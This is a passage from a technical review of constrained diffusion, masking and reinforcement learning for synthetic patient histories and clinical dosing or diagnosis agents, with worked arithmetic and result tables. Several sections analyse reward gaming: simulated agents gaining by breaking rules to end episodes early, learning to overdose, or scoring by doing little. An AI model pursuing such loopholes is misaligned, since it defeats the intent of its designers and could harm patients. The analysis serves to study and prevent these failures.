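If a patient starts with no drug in the body and takes a dose of 1 at every step, exposure rises to 1, 1.78, 2.39, 2.86 and then 3.23. It levels off at about 4.5, where the body clears as much as each new dose adds. A limit of 3 therefore allows a constant dose of at most 0.66, because the body clears 22% of the drug at each step.

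Researchers like these simulators because they can show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which hospital records never show. *Causal Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Outcome Distributions in Longitudinal Data* (2026) uses one for this reason.

### How ADMIT generates the next state

A neural network compresses a patient's measurements at each step into 16 numbers, and a decoder turns such numbers back into measurements. The diffusion model works only with the 16 numbers. Given the patient's history and the planned doses, it generates how the numbers change over the next few steps.

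To train it, the program takes a change from an example history and mixes it with random noise:

**noisy change = √ᾱ · true change + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise**

At ᾱ = 0.36, for example, the mixture is 0.6 times the true change plus 0.8 times the noise. The model takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate a change, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a plausible change remains. The program adds the new states to the history and repeats the process for the next few steps. If the program alters a state before adding it, everything generated afterwards can change too.

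### Lowering the exposure of a generated state

Han and colleagues apply the exposure limit at exactly this point. If the exposure predicted from a new state is above the limit, the program shifts the 16 numbers in the direction that lowers it fastest:

**z ← z − [ max(0, Ĉ(z) − C_max) / (‖∇Ĉ(z)‖² + ε) ] · ∇Ĉ(z)**

- z is the patient's state, the 16 numbers.
- Ĉ(z) is the exposure predicted from that state, and C_max is the limit.
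- ∇Ĉ(z) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which predicted exposure rises fastest. Its length ‖∇Ĉ(z)‖ is how fast.
- ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose predicted exposure is 3.8, the limit is 3, and exposure changes by 2 for every unit of movement along the gradient. The program then moves the state by 0.4 units to remove the excess of 0.8. A single move is enough only if exposure changes at a constant rate along the way, so the program repeats the calculation. Han and colleagues used three iterations.

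Three iterations may be too few. If predicted exposure were the square of a single number, they would reduce an exposure of 4.84 to 3.17, then 3.002, then 3.0000005, which is close enough for most purposes but still above the limit of 3. A more sharply curved relationship can leave a larger excess. The adjustment also stalls where exposure hardly responds to changes in the state. If the squared length of the gradient is a hundredth of ε, each iteration removes only about 1% of the excess.

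Projection guarantees compliance only if it reaches the permitted range, and corrections made through a decoder may not reach it. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) corrects images in a similar way and notes that such a step is not generally a projection. Its convergence guarantee requires smoothness and a convex set of permitted outputs. The limit "exposure of at most 3" defines a convex set, but a neural network's prediction of exposure may not be smooth enough. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) reports, also for images, that decoder errors distort the boundary between permitted and forbidden outputs.

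### Violations in 512 simulated patients

Han and colleagues generated histories for 512 simulated patients under constant treatment, with an exposure limit of 3. The table gives the share of generated states above the limit.

| Treatment-persistence setting | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89.6% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 92.8% | 27.7% |

The high rates without adjustment are expected if constant treatment means a dose of 1, because exposure then stays above 3 from the fifth dose onwards. The gap between 1.0% and 27.7% is harder to explain. Han and colleagues say that enforcement varies with the simulation setting, but they do not define the persistence parameter for this test or give a reason for the gap.

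One possible reason is a lack of training examples. In another of their experiments, each simulated dose tends towards 0.9 times the previous one. If the persistence parameter controls this tendency, patients at a setting of 0 rarely receive a long run of high doses, so the training data contain few states with high exposure. Constant treatment would then lead to states unlike those in the training data, where the model's exposure predictions may change erratically in response to small changes in the state. An experiment that varied the number of iterations at both settings could help show whether the cause is a lack of examples or too little computation.

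Each figure comes from a single run, and the number of patients does not reduce the variation between runs. When Han and colleagues repeated a different experiment with three training runs, most comparisons varied more with the run than with the choice of test patients. The drop from 89.6% to 1.0% is too large to dismiss as chance, but a second run at a setting of 0 might well leave 15% or 40% instead of 27.7%.

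The rates are also percentages of states, not patients. If all histories are equally long, a rate of 27.7% means that at least 27.7% of the histories, and possibly all of them, contain a violation.

Like other projected values, the adjusted exposures probably cluster at the limit. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) warns that repeated projection can pull samples towards the nearest permitted points until the samples lose their variety. The effect could be severe in this case because about nine in ten states were above the limit before adjustment.

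### Doses that contradict the drug level

The adjustment changes the patient's state but leaves the dosing plan alone. Han and colleagues warn that the unchanged plan may itself imply exposure above the limit. With a dose of 1 at every step and a perfect adjustment, a record would look like this:

| Dose number | Dose in the record | Exposure implied by the doses | Exposure in the record | Dose that would explain it |
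|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.23 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 3.52 | 3.00 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 0.66 |

From the fifth dose on, the recorded doses and drug levels are inconsistent. The patient takes a dose of 1, but the drug level matches a dose of 0.77 or 0.66. The recorded exposure shows no violation, but recalculating exposure from the doses reveals one at every step from the fifth. The experiment's low violation rates therefore apply to the generated states and do not show that the dosing plan was acceptable.

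The contradiction also distorts comparisons between treatments. Constant doses of 0.8 and 1 should produce exposures of about 3.6 and 4.5. After adjustment both are 3, so a researcher could conclude that the higher dose makes no difference to the drug level. The 16 numbers also describe the tumour, so changing them to lower exposure can change the tumour's size. That change would look like a response to treatment, although no treatment caused it.

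Han and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the state changes the modelled response, but they did not measure treatment effects with the limit switched on. Their evidence that ADMIT predicts the effects of dosing comes from a separate experiment, in which the planned doses ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Even a constant dose of 0.6 leads to an exposure of about 2.7, so exposure in that experiment would rarely have reached a limit of 3.

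In that experiment, ADMIT predicted how tumour volume changes when the same total dose follows a different schedule. Its error was lower than if the schedule were assumed to make no difference, by 78% for a schedule with higher doses at the start and by 69% for one with a temporary dose reduction. Giving the model the correct exposure as an extra input lowered its error in predicting tumour volume from 0.62 to 0.50, but the predicted benefit of a higher dose fell from 96% to 84% of its true size. More realistic histories can therefore still understate a drug's effect, even without a limit on exposure.

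### Changing the dose as well

As an alternative, Han and colleagues describe an action gate that blocks any dose that would take exposure above the threshold. In the example, the gate allows four doses of 1, blocks the fifth, allows the sixth and blocks the seventh. If the program calculates exposure from the doses actually given, the drug level always agrees with the doses and the limit holds exactly, without repeated approximation. The disadvantage is that the patient no longer receives constant treatment, so the history does not show what would happen under it. Han and colleagues report no results for the gate.

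Another solution is to generate the drug levels first and work out the doses from them. In *DDAT*, Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025) do something similar for robots. They call a sequence of states *admissible* only if some permitted action leads from each state to the next. Their program goes through a generated sequence in order and replaces each state with the nearest one the robot could reach from the previous state.

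This is easy for exposure because it is a single number. If exposure is 2 and doses range from 0 to 1, the next exposure must lie between 1.56 and 2.56. A generated value of 2.2 is possible and implies a dose of 0.64, which the program can record. If the generated value is 3, the program replaces it with 2.56, the highest possible value, which implies a dose of 1. When exposure is high, the limit of 3 removes part of the range. If the drug comes only in tablets, the program would have to round the dose of 0.64 to a whole number of tablets and then recalculate the exposure.

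With more complex states, correcting one step at a time can fail. Bouvier and colleagues give an example in which a simulated hopping robot's corrected path drifts far from the generated one, even though the robot could follow a path close to it. Each correction is the smallest available at that step but makes later ones larger. They reduce the problem by also applying corrections during training, so that the model learns to generate paths that need less correction.

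They note that generating the actions first and calculating the states from them avoids inadmissible sequences altogether, but sequences of robot actions are erratic and harder for a model to learn. Whether the same is true of doses probably depends on the drug. A tablet taken every morning is easy to predict, but staff may change the rate of a vasopressor infusion many times a day.

### Histories written as levels and directions

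Kord and Hess (2026), in *Train-Only-Constrained LM for Synthetic Clinical Trajectories*, control change over time without adjusting any hidden state. They use a small language model that generates each visit as a series of tokens. For each of six biomarkers, a level token places the value in one of five bands, and a direction token marks whether it has fallen, stayed flat or risen since the last visit. The data come from about 5,000 simulated patients and contain no drugs or doses.

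The language model chooses the levels, with an adjustment to the score that it gives each one:

**adjusted score = model's score + λ · log(frequency in the training data)**

The parameter λ sets the strength of the adjustment, which makes common levels more likely but rules none out. The adjustment may have very little effect, because Kord and Hess divide the training values into quintiles. If each level contains a fifth of the values, the formula adds the same amount to all five scores, and the probabilities of the levels stay the same.

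The program draws the directions from a table of transition probabilities for each biomarker, not from the language model. It estimates these probabilities from the training data. If a biomarker rises again after 60% of its rises in the training data, the generated biomarker does so about 60% of the time. The table shows which changes the generator will produce, which is much harder to see from the 16 numbers in ADMIT.

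An explicit table can omit hard constraints. Kord and Hess add one to every count so that rare transitions keep some probability. If a rise in a biomarker was followed by another rise 60 times, by no change 40 times and never by a fall, the adjusted counts are 61, 41 and 1, and the generator produces a fall after about 1% of rises. To forbid a transition, a designer would have to set its probability to zero. The table also accounts only for the previous direction of change, so it could not enforce a limit on accumulated exposure.

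This design can produce the same kind of contradiction as ADMIT's adjusted states. The program draws the direction without using the levels, so a biomarker may rise from the second band to the fourth while the table supplies the token for a fall. If all three directions were equally likely, a third of such rises would be given that token. Kord and Hess report no check for this. A program could avoid the problem by calculating each direction from the levels, or by drawing the direction first and allowing only levels that fit it.

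### Results of the audits

Kord and Hess compared their generator with a version that leaves both levels and directions to the language model.

| Audit | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a classifier that separates generated from original patients (0.5 is best) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mismatch in the transitions between directions (0 is best) | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Distance between the distributions of generated and original data (0 is best) | 0.212 | 0.031 |

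The second result is almost guaranteed, because the generator draws its directions from a table of the same transitions. The third result gives little reason to use a language model, because a simple sampler reached a distance of 0.008 by drawing levels from their overall frequencies and directions from a transition table. The sampler's mismatch in transitions was higher, however, at 0.123.

Other results are hard to reconcile with a test set of 750 patients. Kord and Hess report a correlation of 0.44 with a p-value of 0.29, which would fit a sample of about eight. For the privacy audit, they set a distance threshold so that about 5% of training patients lie within it of another training patient. No generated patient was that close to a training patient, but neither were any of the 750 original patients held back for testing, when at least 5% of them should have been. The audit therefore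 provides little evidence about privacy.

A prediction model trained on the generated data explained 62% of the variation in the test data, compared with 83% for one trained on the original data. The confidence interval for the difference is so wide that the generated data could be much worse than the original data or even better.

### Combining these methods with reinforcement learning

Token masking carries over most directly, since a language model such as the one in *DISCO-TAB* generates one token at a time. But masking changes the mix of records. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where the only valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives every string the same probability, 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid output. With a mask it makes up half, because the model generates 0 as the first digit half the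 time and the mask then forces the other zeros.

For patient records, this distortion can be useful. In the earlier example of patients with kidney disease, rejecting invalid records cut these patients' share of the data from 5% to 2.2%. A mask that blocks the forbidden drug after the diagnosis would keep their share at 5%. But the entry generated in place of a blocked one may be poor. If the model assigns a probability of 98% to a forbidden dose and 1.5% and 0.5% to two permitted doses, the mask raises the permitted doses to 75% and 25%, although both were unlikely before masking.

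Reinforcement learning can help the model choose better among the permitted options. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with the mask switched on, so every output in training is valid and the reward only has to measure quality. The reward combines how likely the output is under the original model without the mask and how well that model can reconstruct the input from the output. The trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than untrained ones under the same mask. The tasks included translating into sign-language notation and finding names in text, but none involved patient records. In a clinical generator, a discriminator's score could replace this reward.

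Correcting doses during training causes a different problem. When exposure is already at 3, the largest permitted dose is 0.66, so proposals of 0.8 and 1 both become 0.66 and earn the same reward, and the generator gets no signal that 0.8 was closer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and shows how it can stall learning. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty would be about 0.02 for the first proposal and 0.12 for the second. The paper's examples are control tasks such as balancing a quadrotor, and its theory does not cover PPO, the method that trains RLSyn and *DISCO-TAB*.

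ADMIT's state adjustment would be riskier to combine with reinforcement learning. Suppose a dosing policy treats the simulated patients, and its reward rises when tumours shrink and falls when exposure exceeds 3. The adjustment keeps exposure near 3 whatever the dose, so the policy incurs almost no penalty for choosing a dose of 1 instead of 0.66. If the simulated tumour still responds to the dose, the policy will learn to overdose, and its histories will show the extra benefit without the extra exposure. An action gate would prevent this, because a blocked dose can't shrink the tumour either. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a generator under an exposure limit. Han and colleagues left the limit out when they moved from the tumour simulator to intensive-care records with simulated outcomes.

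## Simulators that allow only permitted actions

Some simulators apply built-in rules from the agent's first training step. They are the closest available test of reinforcement learning restricted to permitted states, actions and rewards. The agents in this section choose questions, tests and treatments, so they resemble dosing policies more than data generators. However, running them on simulated patients produces synthetic histories, as in *MedGym*.

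### Feasible actions can still be harmful

*Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* (2025), a workshop paper, trains an agent with PPO on virtual patient cases. The state combines the clinical text with physiological measurements, and a mask restricts the agent to clinically feasible actions. The agent takes 75% of the actions that the cases call for and avoids more than 96% of harmful actions.

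An action can be feasible but harmful, such as giving penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A mask that checks only feasibility allows this action, and the agent has to learn from the reward to avoid it. The 96% would then be a result of training rather than a guarantee from the mask.

The figure is also a share of harmful actions, not of patients. If each case offered 20 harmful actions and the agent avoided 96% of them, it would still take an average of 0.8 per case.

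The 75% rate of taking indicated actions matters as much as the 96% rate of avoiding harmful ones, because an agent that did nothing would avoid every harmful action. A mask can do little to make the agent take the remaining 25% of indicated actions, because it can force an action only by removing all the others.

The agent's strategy resembles a conservative checklist that favours completeness over efficiency. Its safety was lower for geriatric patients, a difference the overall safety rate does not show. If used to generate clinical data, such an agent might give very different patients much the same work-up.

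### Admissible actions and missed referrals

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, simulate visits to a general practitioner (GP), based on 2,428 real cases that two senior physicians checked. One language model plays the patient and another the doctor, for at most ten turns. The doctor has six kinds of action, and a mask permits some of them at each stage:

| Stage of the visit | Admissible actions |
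|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | ask, examine, test, diagnose, refer |
| After a diagnosis | treat |

Treating and referring both end the visit. The mask prevents treatment without a diagnosis but does not prevent wrong referral decisions, so the benchmark measures those separately. It assigns a safety cost of 1 if the visit ends with a missed or unnecessary referral and 0 otherwise.

The table shows some of the results for 485 test patients, 201 of whom needed a referral. The last two rows show the Qwen model after reinforcement learning.

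| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary training | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5, constrained training | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested without further training had missed-referral rates of 39.3% to 90.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended the visit correctly most often, in 60.2% of cases. An agent that treated every patient would be correct in 58.6% of cases, because a GP could safely treat 284 of the 485 patients.

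The mask can force a missed referral. In one case, the agent finds an irregular rectal mass in a patient with bloody stools. The untrained Qwen model orders another test, diagnoses rectal cancer and treats it locally. After the diagnosis, the mask allows only treatment, whereas a real GP could still refer the patient.

The prompt includes a warning that only treatment can follow a diagnosis, so agents can avoid this problem by referring the patient first. The benchmark scores the type of action that ends the visit, so an agent that diagnosed cancer and wrote "urgent referral to oncology" in its treatment plan would still count as missing the referral. The published rates of missed referrals may therefore be somewhat too high.

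A mask that also enforced the referral rule would have to block diagnosis for every patient who needs a specialist. This would reveal who those patients are, which is what the agent is supposed to find out. This is less of a problem for a generator, because its designer can decide before generation which patients will need a referral, much as Shabadi and colleagues assign each trial subject a journey, and the mask can then use that decision.

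The mask also doesn't check the content of an action. It allows "Treat" after any diagnosis, whatever drug and dose the plan contains. During training, a language model compares the plan with the real doctor's and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Unsafe and irrelevant plans both score 0, so the agent is penalized no more for a tenfold overdose than for useless advice.

### Training with a cost for wrong referrals

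Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model in two ways, both with the mask on. The ordinary method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a group of runs of the same case, much as the tuning of ETHOS compared continuations of one history. The constrained version adds a Lagrangian penalty for each cost:

**advantage = Z(reward) − λ₁ · Z(safety cost) − λ₂ · Z(test cost)**

Z is how many standard deviations a run lies above its group's average, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the penalties. The limit on the safety cost is zero and the measured cost is never negative, so λ₁ can rise during training but never fall. Chen and colleagues cap λ₁ at 6 to keep training stable, and once it reaches the cap, it works like a fixed penalty. They state that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

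Constrained training reduced missed referrals from 89.6% to 82.1%, and ordinary training reduced them to 83.6%. The difference between the two methods is three of the 201 patients, too few to show that the constraint helped.

The effect may be small because many groups contain no referral to reinforce. Suppose a group consists of eight runs of a case in which the patient needs a specialist. If one run ends in referral and seven in treatment, the referral's safety cost is 2.6 standard deviations below average, and a penalty of 6 strongly reinforces it. If all eight end in treatment, their safety costs are equal, so the safety term is zero for each run and provides no signal to correct the error. If each run has a 10% chance of referral, 43% of groups contain no referral.

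The environment also deducts 5 points when an agent attempts an inadmissible action. That penalty would be unnecessary if the mask made such attempts impossible. When an agent writes its actions as text, a designer should count these attempts separately, because they show what the agent would do without the mask.

### Restricting actions, states and rewards together

*ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026) restricts all three parts of the problem. It simulates Alzheimer's disease with a model trained on 12,984 visits by 1,905 people. Every six months, for up to 11 years, the agent chooses any of 16 drug classes or no medication. The model then predicts the patient's memory score, brain volumes and other measurements at the next visit.

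| Part | Restriction | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | at least one option, and no drugs alongside "no medication" | reward of −10; the episode ends |
| States | every feature within three standard deviations of its training mean | reward of 0; the episode ends |
| Rewards | scaled change in memory score, between −10 and 10 | larger changes count as 10 or −10 |

The rules on actions have little to do with medicine. The 17 options allow 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, and the rules exclude exactly half of them, all either empty or self-contradictory. Every combination of drugs remains valid, including all 16 classes at once. The rules therefore allow a steroid with an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, although the two together raise the risk of stomach bleeding. The simulator does not model doses, and each class is either on or off for six months.

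The penalty for an invalid choice is also surprisingly mild. Memory usually declines in Alzheimer's disease, so most policies lose points over time. In tests on 1,000 simulated patients, giving no drugs averaged a total of −17.81, and a policy that imitates real prescribing averaged −13.72. An agent that broke a rule at the first step would finish with −10, better than both. An agent early in training might therefore have an incentive to break a rule, but the best trained policy, which used PPO, did not because it averaged 3.38.

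The zero reward for leaving the permitted range creates a similar incentive. Brady and Yeh chose it so that agents would neither gain nor lose from failures of the prediction model. But an agent that expects to lose about a point at every further visit gains by leaving the range, because it then stops with a reward of zero.

Their averages suggest that the trained agents' episodes ended early. Dividing the total reward by the reward per step gives about 19 steps for the imitation policy and 12 or 13 for the PPO policy, out of a possible 22. This is a rough estimate, and Brady and Yeh don't report how often either check ended an episode. If the estimate is right, the PPO policy's patients also had about three fewer years to decline, which would make their final memory scores look better than they should.

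The state check tests each feature at each visit separately. Memory scores in the data have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 1.16, so any score from −3.10 to 3.86 passes. A patient could go from severe impairment to excellent memory in six months without triggering the check. The reward for such a jump is capped at 10 points, but a rise of only 0.42 is enough to reach that cap.

The same check rejects some real patients. The average age is 76.2 with a standard deviation of 7.4, so the upper limit is 98.4, but the data include someone aged 103. A simulated 90-year-old reaches the limit after about eight and a half years on any treatment. The check would work even less well for yes-or-no features, because any patient with a trait found in fewer than 10% of patients is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Since 93% of the participants are white, a check that covered race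 would exclude everyone else.

Brady and Yeh argue that their agents did not exploit the simulator. The predicted histories did not differ significantly from real ones, and the agents based their decisions on sensible features, for example by withholding drugs from patients with good memories. However, the comparison used the treatments that the real patients received, so it provides little evidence about combinations that doctors rarely prescribe, which a trained agent is free to try.

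### What masks do to learning

A mask can also affect what the agent learns. Liu (2026) studied this in *Auditability Is Not One Property* using CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points. The program extracted rules such as "push left in this situation" from the agent's earlier behaviour. Whenever a rule applied, a mask removed every other action, which happened in 36.7% to 74.4% of training steps, depending on the run.

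The agent learns nothing from those steps. Its training method changes the network in proportion to this quantity:

**gradient of log π(a | s) × return**

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action, and the return is the total reward that followed. If only one action remains, its probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0 whatever the network's parameters are, so the gradient is also 0.

The same arithmetic applies to a dosing mask. After four 1,000 mg doses of paracetamol within 24 hours, the mask permits only 0 mg, so the generator learns nothing about dosing at that step. This does no harm while the mask stays on, because the generator has no choice to make. If someone later removes the mask, the network may write a fifth dose, since training at those steps never made one less likely. The generator can still learn about dosing at steps where the mask permits several doses.

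Liu compared masked and unmasked training in eight pairs of runs:

| Training | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | no mask | 327.0 |
| Mask | mask | 271.6 |
| Mask | no mask | 225.1 |

Individual results differed widely, which the averages do not show. With the mask on throughout, three runs scored higher than their unmasked counterparts and five scored lower. One network trained with the mask scored 486.4 without it but 96.1 when the rules overrode its choices.

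Some of the damage may come from how the rules were derived. The program updated them every 50 episodes from behaviour that the mask had already restricted. On average, the mask had produced 68% of the observations behind the final rules, and the program never withdrew a rule. A limit from a drug label doesn't have this problem, because training cannot change it. A team that derived rules from synthetic records and then used them to generate more records could easily create the same feedback loop.

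An agent can also learn bad habits from a simulator with too few actions. DoctorAgent-RL trained in a simulator where a doctor can only ask questions and diagnose, so it never learned to use tests or examinations. In the six-action benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that it spent more than a third of its turns repeating questions. It ended 15.7% of visits correctly, compared with 47.4% for the untrained Qwen model of the same size.

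### Rewards for outcomes and for steps

One way to restrict rewards is to cancel them after any serious violation. In *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), which simulates emergency medicine, the reward is the share of criteria the agent meets, such as ordering the right test, but it drops to zero if the agent fails a single safety-critical criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one such criterion in 27.5% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%, though neither had trained in this environment.

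Dent warns against using this reward for training as it stands. In a pilot, agents passed 92.9% of the checks that required restraint, so a trained agent could collect reward by doing very little. Because a serious violation cancels the reward, any violations after the first carry no further penalty. A run that meets ten of eleven criteria can also score zero, the same as one that meets none, so the reward gives little indication of how to improve.

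An agent can also learn a poor procedure without breaking any explicit rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model in three small simulators, including one for dosing an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. The agent can ask about signs of clotting or bleeding risk before it chooses no treatment, a reduced dose or a full dose. Its score is the value of that choice for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question.

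They compared this outcome reward with a *dense* reward, which also gives credit for individual questions:

**training reward = value of the decision − 0.03 × questions + λ × reduction in uncertainty**

Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions. A useful question reduces it by about 0.33, so at λ = 0.1 the agent receives 0.033 in extra credit, slightly more than the penalty for asking. The table shows the agent's behaviour after training, with scores that exclude the extra credit.

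| λ | Net reward for a useful question | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | −0.030 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The net reward leaves out any improvement in the final decision. The best possible procedure asks roughly three questions per case. The agent came close to that number only at λ = 0.1, but it scored highest when it asked the fewest questions. Even perfect questioning improves the score by only 0.075 over always making the same choice, so a moderately skilled agent gains more by asking fewer questions.

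The second simulator covers acute chest and abdominal pain. The outcome reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the score for high-risk patients from 0.160 to 0.098. The dense reward raised the average to 0.313 and barely changed the high-risk score, which was 0.157. The test set had only two high-risk patients, so their scores are very weak evidence. The 35 moderate-risk patients provide better evidence: at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score for 67% of them with the dense reward and 38% with the outcome reward.

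In the third simulator, which covers repeat prescriptions, the agent first learned from examples of careful questioning. Training on the outcome reward then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score for the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

Murphy and Saenz also tested the effect of gaps in the examples. After they removed all high-risk patients from the examples for the second simulator, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choice to reward. When they kept 30% of those patients, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts, but further training did not reliably make up for the missing examples.

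A generator with an outcome reward, such as the tuned ETHOS model, could develop the same habits. It could write histories in which patients start an anticoagulant after a single question, at a dose within every limit. Those records would violate a trial protocol that required a bleeding history and a kidney test first. A mask could block treatment until the record contained both results, as the GP simulator requires a diagnosis before treatment. However, the generator could still write a dose that doesn't take those results into account.

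## Simulated patients: do constraints hold after training?

A dosing policy that learns to stay within its limits on one group of patients may exceed them on others. Insulin is a good test case because the same dose lowers glucose much more in some people than in others. Three studies from 2026 train policies on simulated people with diabetes. All three build on the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for glucose and insulin that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The policies choose treatments rather than write records, but every run also produces a synthetic trajectory.

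### A simulator that checks every dose

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) simulate ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, or type 2, in which it makes some but responds poorly. Type 2 patients may or may not use an insulin pump.

Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, such as the glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a *bolus* (a single extra dose of insulin), some carbohydrate, both or neither. The simulator carries out a recommendation only if it passes these checks:

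- no bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL
- no extra meal when glucose is above 200 mg/dL, and none within an hour of the last one
- no bolus within an hour of the last one
- at most eight boluses and seven meals a day

An emergency meal for low glucose overrides the checks on meals. The daily caps hold for every patient because the simulator ignores any request beyond them. Checks like these can't guarantee a safe glucose level, because insulin keeps working for hours. A bolus that the simulator permits at 110 mg/dL can later take the patient below 70, and refusing another bolus at that point is too late to help.

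The reward compares two simple forecasts of the next two hours, one with the recommended action and one without it. The policy earns more the further the action lowers the predicted risk, minus small deductions for frequent treatment. The cost depends on glucose G at each step:

**cost = 0.35 × [ 3(70 − G)₊/20 + 10((54 − G)₊/20)² + (G − 180)₊/50 + 4((G − 250)₊/50)² + terms for rapid change ]**

The subscript ₊ means that a negative difference counts as zero. At a steady 60 mg/dL, for example, only the first term applies, and the cost is 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.53 per step. The limit on the expected total is 100. If that limit applies to the undiscounted total for a one-day episode of 288 steps, a patient could spend almost 16 hours at 60 mg/dL without exceeding it.

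A policy can therefore satisfy the training constraint and still treat patients badly. Kwon and colleagues judge the policies by two clinical measures instead. *Time in range* is the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index* is the average of a score that rises steeply as glucose becomes very low or very high. A reading of 70 or 180 scores about 8, and a reading of 50 or 250 scores about 22. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of what a safe policy should achieve.

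### Eight algorithms and one training patient

Every age group and type of diabetes had a separate policy. Each policy trained for 5 million steps, in one-day episodes, on only the first patient in the age group. The test lasted seven days and used the other nine patients in the group, with no further training. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Algorithm | How it handles the cost limit | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
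|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lag | the same penalty, with a different way of limiting each update | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | keeps each update within an approximation of the limit | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | solves a similar problem with simpler mathematics | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
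| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| CUP | updates the policy, then projects it back towards the limit | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| PCPO | also projects the policy | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the new patients, where their time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. PCPO had already failed in training, so its result can't show whether a good policy carries over to new patients. The other seven scored very similarly on new patients despite handling the limit differently, which suggests that a better training algorithm of this kind would not close the gap.

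Kwon and colleagues also measured performance on the training patient over seven days, so the drop comes from changing the patient, not from the longer episodes. They do not test the effect of episode length separately. The cost limit cannot be applied unchanged to a longer episode, because a policy that accumulates a cost of 100 in a day would accumulate about 700 in a week even if it performed just as well.

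Some of the drop may occur because the first patient in each group is unusually easy to treat. If so, even a policy trained on the other nine patients would score lower on those nine. Training a policy on each test patient would settle this, but the experiment does not include that comparison.

### Why the same policy fails on another patient

Suppose the policy has learned to give 2 units of insulin when glucose is 200 mg/dL. In the training patient, each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the dose brings it to 120. In a new patient, each unit lowers it by 70, so the same dose brings it to 60. The policy's inputs can be identical for both patients before the dose, because none of the 14 numbers it receives describes sensitivity to insulin.

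Training adjusts the policy until its expected cost for one patient is within the limit. The same policy has a different expected cost for another patient, and nobody has checked that cost against the limit.

A clinician would notice after a dose or two that the new patient responds strongly. The policies have little chance to do so, because their networks have no memory beyond what the 14 numbers contain. Training also gave them no need to detect sensitivity, since it never differed between patients. Training on one patient seems more likely to teach a policy what works for that patient than to force it to learn general rules, though Kwon and colleagues argue for the latter. Training on many patients might shrink the gap considerably, but a policy could still meet a limit on average cost while a few patients react badly.

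The same problem occurs outside medicine. Zubia and colleagues, in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that earlier methods for safely moving a trained agent to a new environment required the safety-relevant dynamics to stay the same. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with unobserved changes in a robot's mass or friction between episodes. It too uses a shield that adapts while the agent is running.

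### A shield that predicts glucose

Kwon and colleagues leave the trained policies unchanged and add a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose. The forecasting model learns several basic glucose curves from simulated data. It then finds the weighted mix of these curves that best fits a patient's recent readings, and uses the same weights to predict the next ones. For example, if one curve falls by 30 mg/dL in an hour, another falls by 60, and the patient's past responses lie halfway between them, the forecast is a fall of 45.

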